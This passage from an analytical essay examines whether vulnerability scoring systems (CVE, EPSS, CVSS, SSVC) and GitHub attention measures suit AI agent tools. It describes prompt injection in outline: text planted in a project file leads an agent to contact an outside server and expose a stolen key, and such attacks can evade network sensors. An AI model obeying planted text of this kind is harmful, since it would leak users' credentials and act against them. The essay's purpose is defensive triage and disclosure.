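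Akhoundali and colleagues' best evidence for popularity comes from individual cases. CVE-2024-21683 was marked "rejected", but 166 people had interacted with exploit code for it. Leaked messages then showed that a ransomware group had discussed the flaw, and the entry became public in March 2025. In another case, the developers had not replied to a researcher, and the CVE remained unpublished even though a ransomware group had used the flaw. The entry appeared after they sent the evidence to MITRE, which runs the CVE list. Attention can therefore help correct a mistaken decision to dismiss a report.

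Attention can also be misleading, because people can buy fake stars and some repositories that claim to contain an exploit contain malware instead. Akhoundali and colleagues limited manipulation by counting each person only once per flaw. EPSS version 5 uses a modified form of their measure that counts total stars, forks and watches, so someone who uses several repositories for the same flaw could be counted more than once.

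### Votes, comments and time to fix

Stars on exploit code mainly show interest in an attack, while a vote on a bug report usually comes from someone who wants the developer to fix the problem. No published study seems to have tested whether votes or comments on GitHub security issues predict how severe the issues are or how quickly developers fix them.

Such a study would not be difficult. Researchers could take issues that later led to a security advisory, count the votes each had 28 days after filing, and compare those counts with the final severity and the time to a fix. They would need to include issues that looked like ordinary bugs at first.

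Studies disagree on how a flaw's severity relates to the time it takes to fix. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), which examines how long known flaws remain in open-source code, contrasts its findings with those of an earlier Android study in which more severe flaws survived longer. Severe flaws may get more urgent attention but also need more complicated fixes, so time to fix is an imperfect measure of priority.

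*Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) shows how easily developers can mistake a security problem for an ordinary bug. The researchers reviewed fixes in one version of Linux for bugs that had no known security consequences. Within a few hours, they found one that seriously affected security. They estimated that attackers could have found between four and 16 such bugs at any time in the previous three years. Developers had already fixed these bugs, but many users had not installed the fixes because nobody had told them the bugs affected security.

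Developers could overlook a severe report on Claude Code's tracker in the same way.

### What carries over to agent tools

The CVE record supports judging a flaw's severity, its exposure and the likelihood of attack separately. Attention is useful evidence about that likelihood, so a sudden increase is a good reason to examine a report again, but a lack of attention is weak grounds for closing one.

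The scoring systems themselves are harder to apply to agent tools, because they developed around software that behaves consistently and that customers install and update. Many agent tools combine a program on the user's computer with a model on the vendor's servers. The program has a version number that a scanner can check, but the vendor can change the model without changing that number. A prompt injection might stop working on Monday and work again on Friday while the CVE entry lists the same affected version.

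If a product runs entirely on the vendor's servers, customers have no update to install and do not need to rank its flaws for patching. They may still need a notice from the vendor, because a severity score does not include instructions for dealing with a stolen key.

Variable behaviour also makes scores less informative. CVSS has no field for a success rate, so an attack that works on 5% of attempts can receive the same score as one that works on 95%. A developer could record the success rate and the model tested beside the score.

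The lack of data about attacks is probably the biggest obstacle. EPSS is trained largely on data from sensors that recognise known attacks, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that these sensors are best at detecting attacks over a network. A sentence planted in a project file may look like ordinary text, and the agent's connection to an outside server may look like normal work. A low EPSS score for an agent flaw could therefore mean that attackers are not interested in it or that the sensors miss their attacks.

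Flaws without a CVE have no EPSS score. Guan's findings about the three GitHub agents received no CVEs, and purely behavioural problems do not normally qualify for one. Counting stars on exploit code would not make up for the missing scores, because a one-sentence attack can spread without a repository.

SSVC is easier to adapt because a triage team can answer its questions without a long history of attacks. For Mara's report, the team could ask whether her demonstration works, whether an attacker could automatically plant the text in thousands of projects, and what the stolen key would give access to. But the team should not treat "no known exploit" as evidence that an attack is unlikely, because Akhoundali and colleagues found that CISA's published answers can miss exploit code on GitHub.

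Developers of agent tools may also have better evidence than the public scoring systems do. If they keep records of what their agents read and do, and are allowed to search them, they can look for the planted text described in a report and check whether anyone has used it in an attack. They could then warn the affected users and give CISA the evidence it needs to list the flaw, even if only a few people had been attacked.
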